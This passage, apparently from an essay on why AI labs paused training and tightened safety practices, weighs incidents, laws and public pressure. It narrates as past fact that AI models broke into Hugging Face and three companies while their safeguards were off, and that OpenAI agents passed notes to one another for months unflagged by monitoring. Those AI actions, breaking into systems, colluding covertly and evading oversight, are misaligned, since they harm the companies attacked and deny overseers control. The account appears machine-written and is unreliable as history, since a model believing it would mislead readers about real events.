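Four of the six changes in the table followed something a model had done. The most obvious explanation is that labs respond more to incidents than to expectations, and OpenAI's history supports it. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published that November, OpenAI said it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down. Eight months later, its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled", as Gioino reports, during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three companies.

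Testers can have a good reason to switch off a model's safeguards, because they want to know the worst it could do. But then the test environment has to be secure, and securing it costs little compared with pausing a training run. If leaders' general fears had been enough to produce precautions, we would expect to have seen this sort of precaution first.

However, an incident can reveal a particular fault, such as a hole in a test environment, which the company then fixes, or it can make leaders more afraid of AI in general. The responses to network access look like repairs because they address what went wrong. OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews go further and cover dangers that had not yet caused an accident.

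Some of OpenAI's leaders also sounded more worried after the first incident. In early September, between the two pauses, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Elsewhere he called for "extreme caution", a phrase OpenAI quotes in a policy paper where it promises to help develop international standards for when AI development should slow or stop. We don't know whether Pachocki already believed this in June. If he did, the break-in may only have given him an argument his colleagues could no longer ignore.

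That would fit the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as well. People at OpenAI had to decide in advance what the alignment tests would measure and what score was too low, and they were presumably worried about deceptive models before they had seen this one. Expectations may affect safety mostly by setting the rules that a bad result later triggers. Someone who looked only at the weeks before the decision would attribute it to the test.

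The law clearly affected the labs' safety documents. OpenAI (2026) presented its May framework as an explanation of how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. The index reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Its reviewers thought the frameworks had "weak teeth", with few numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. Neither law is known to have required the pauses or the shelving. But California requires large developers to report serious incidents, so labs are now less able to keep one quiet and have more reason to respond visibly.

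Politicians have also argued against slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that American labs couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. A company can sincerely want to slow down without wanting a government to decide how, but the index's reviewers took such differences between what leaders say and what their companies do as a reason not to rely on leaders' statements.

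Public pressure is the hardest cause to isolate, because the public heard about the incidents at almost the same time as most of the staff, but the order of events helps a little. The August pause came three weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the public reaction to the resignation can't have caused that pause. The reaction could have contributed to the September pause and the decision on GPT-6.1. The November protest of more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters came after all six changes.

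A cleaner test would be an incident that nobody outside the company knew about. According to Gioino, OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI's managers had known about the notes and carried on, that would suggest they paused in August because of the publicity. But the company's monitoring had failed to flag the agents' actions during the break-in, and the managers may not have known about the notes either. The outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have now let in could eventually answer this question, since they will see how each company responds to failures that are never made public.

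One smaller decision by Anthropic can be traced more directly to an expectation. Its 2026 safety goals included investigating some ambitious projects, such as isolated computer networks, by 15 May. In early May it moved the date to 30 September because it thought the same people would do more for safety by speeding up other improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". If its leaders had expected powerful AI in 2040, they would have had time to build the networks. Anthropic did not cite an accident or a law in its explanation. The short timeline changed which safety work seemed worth doing, though not necessarily how much Anthropic did.
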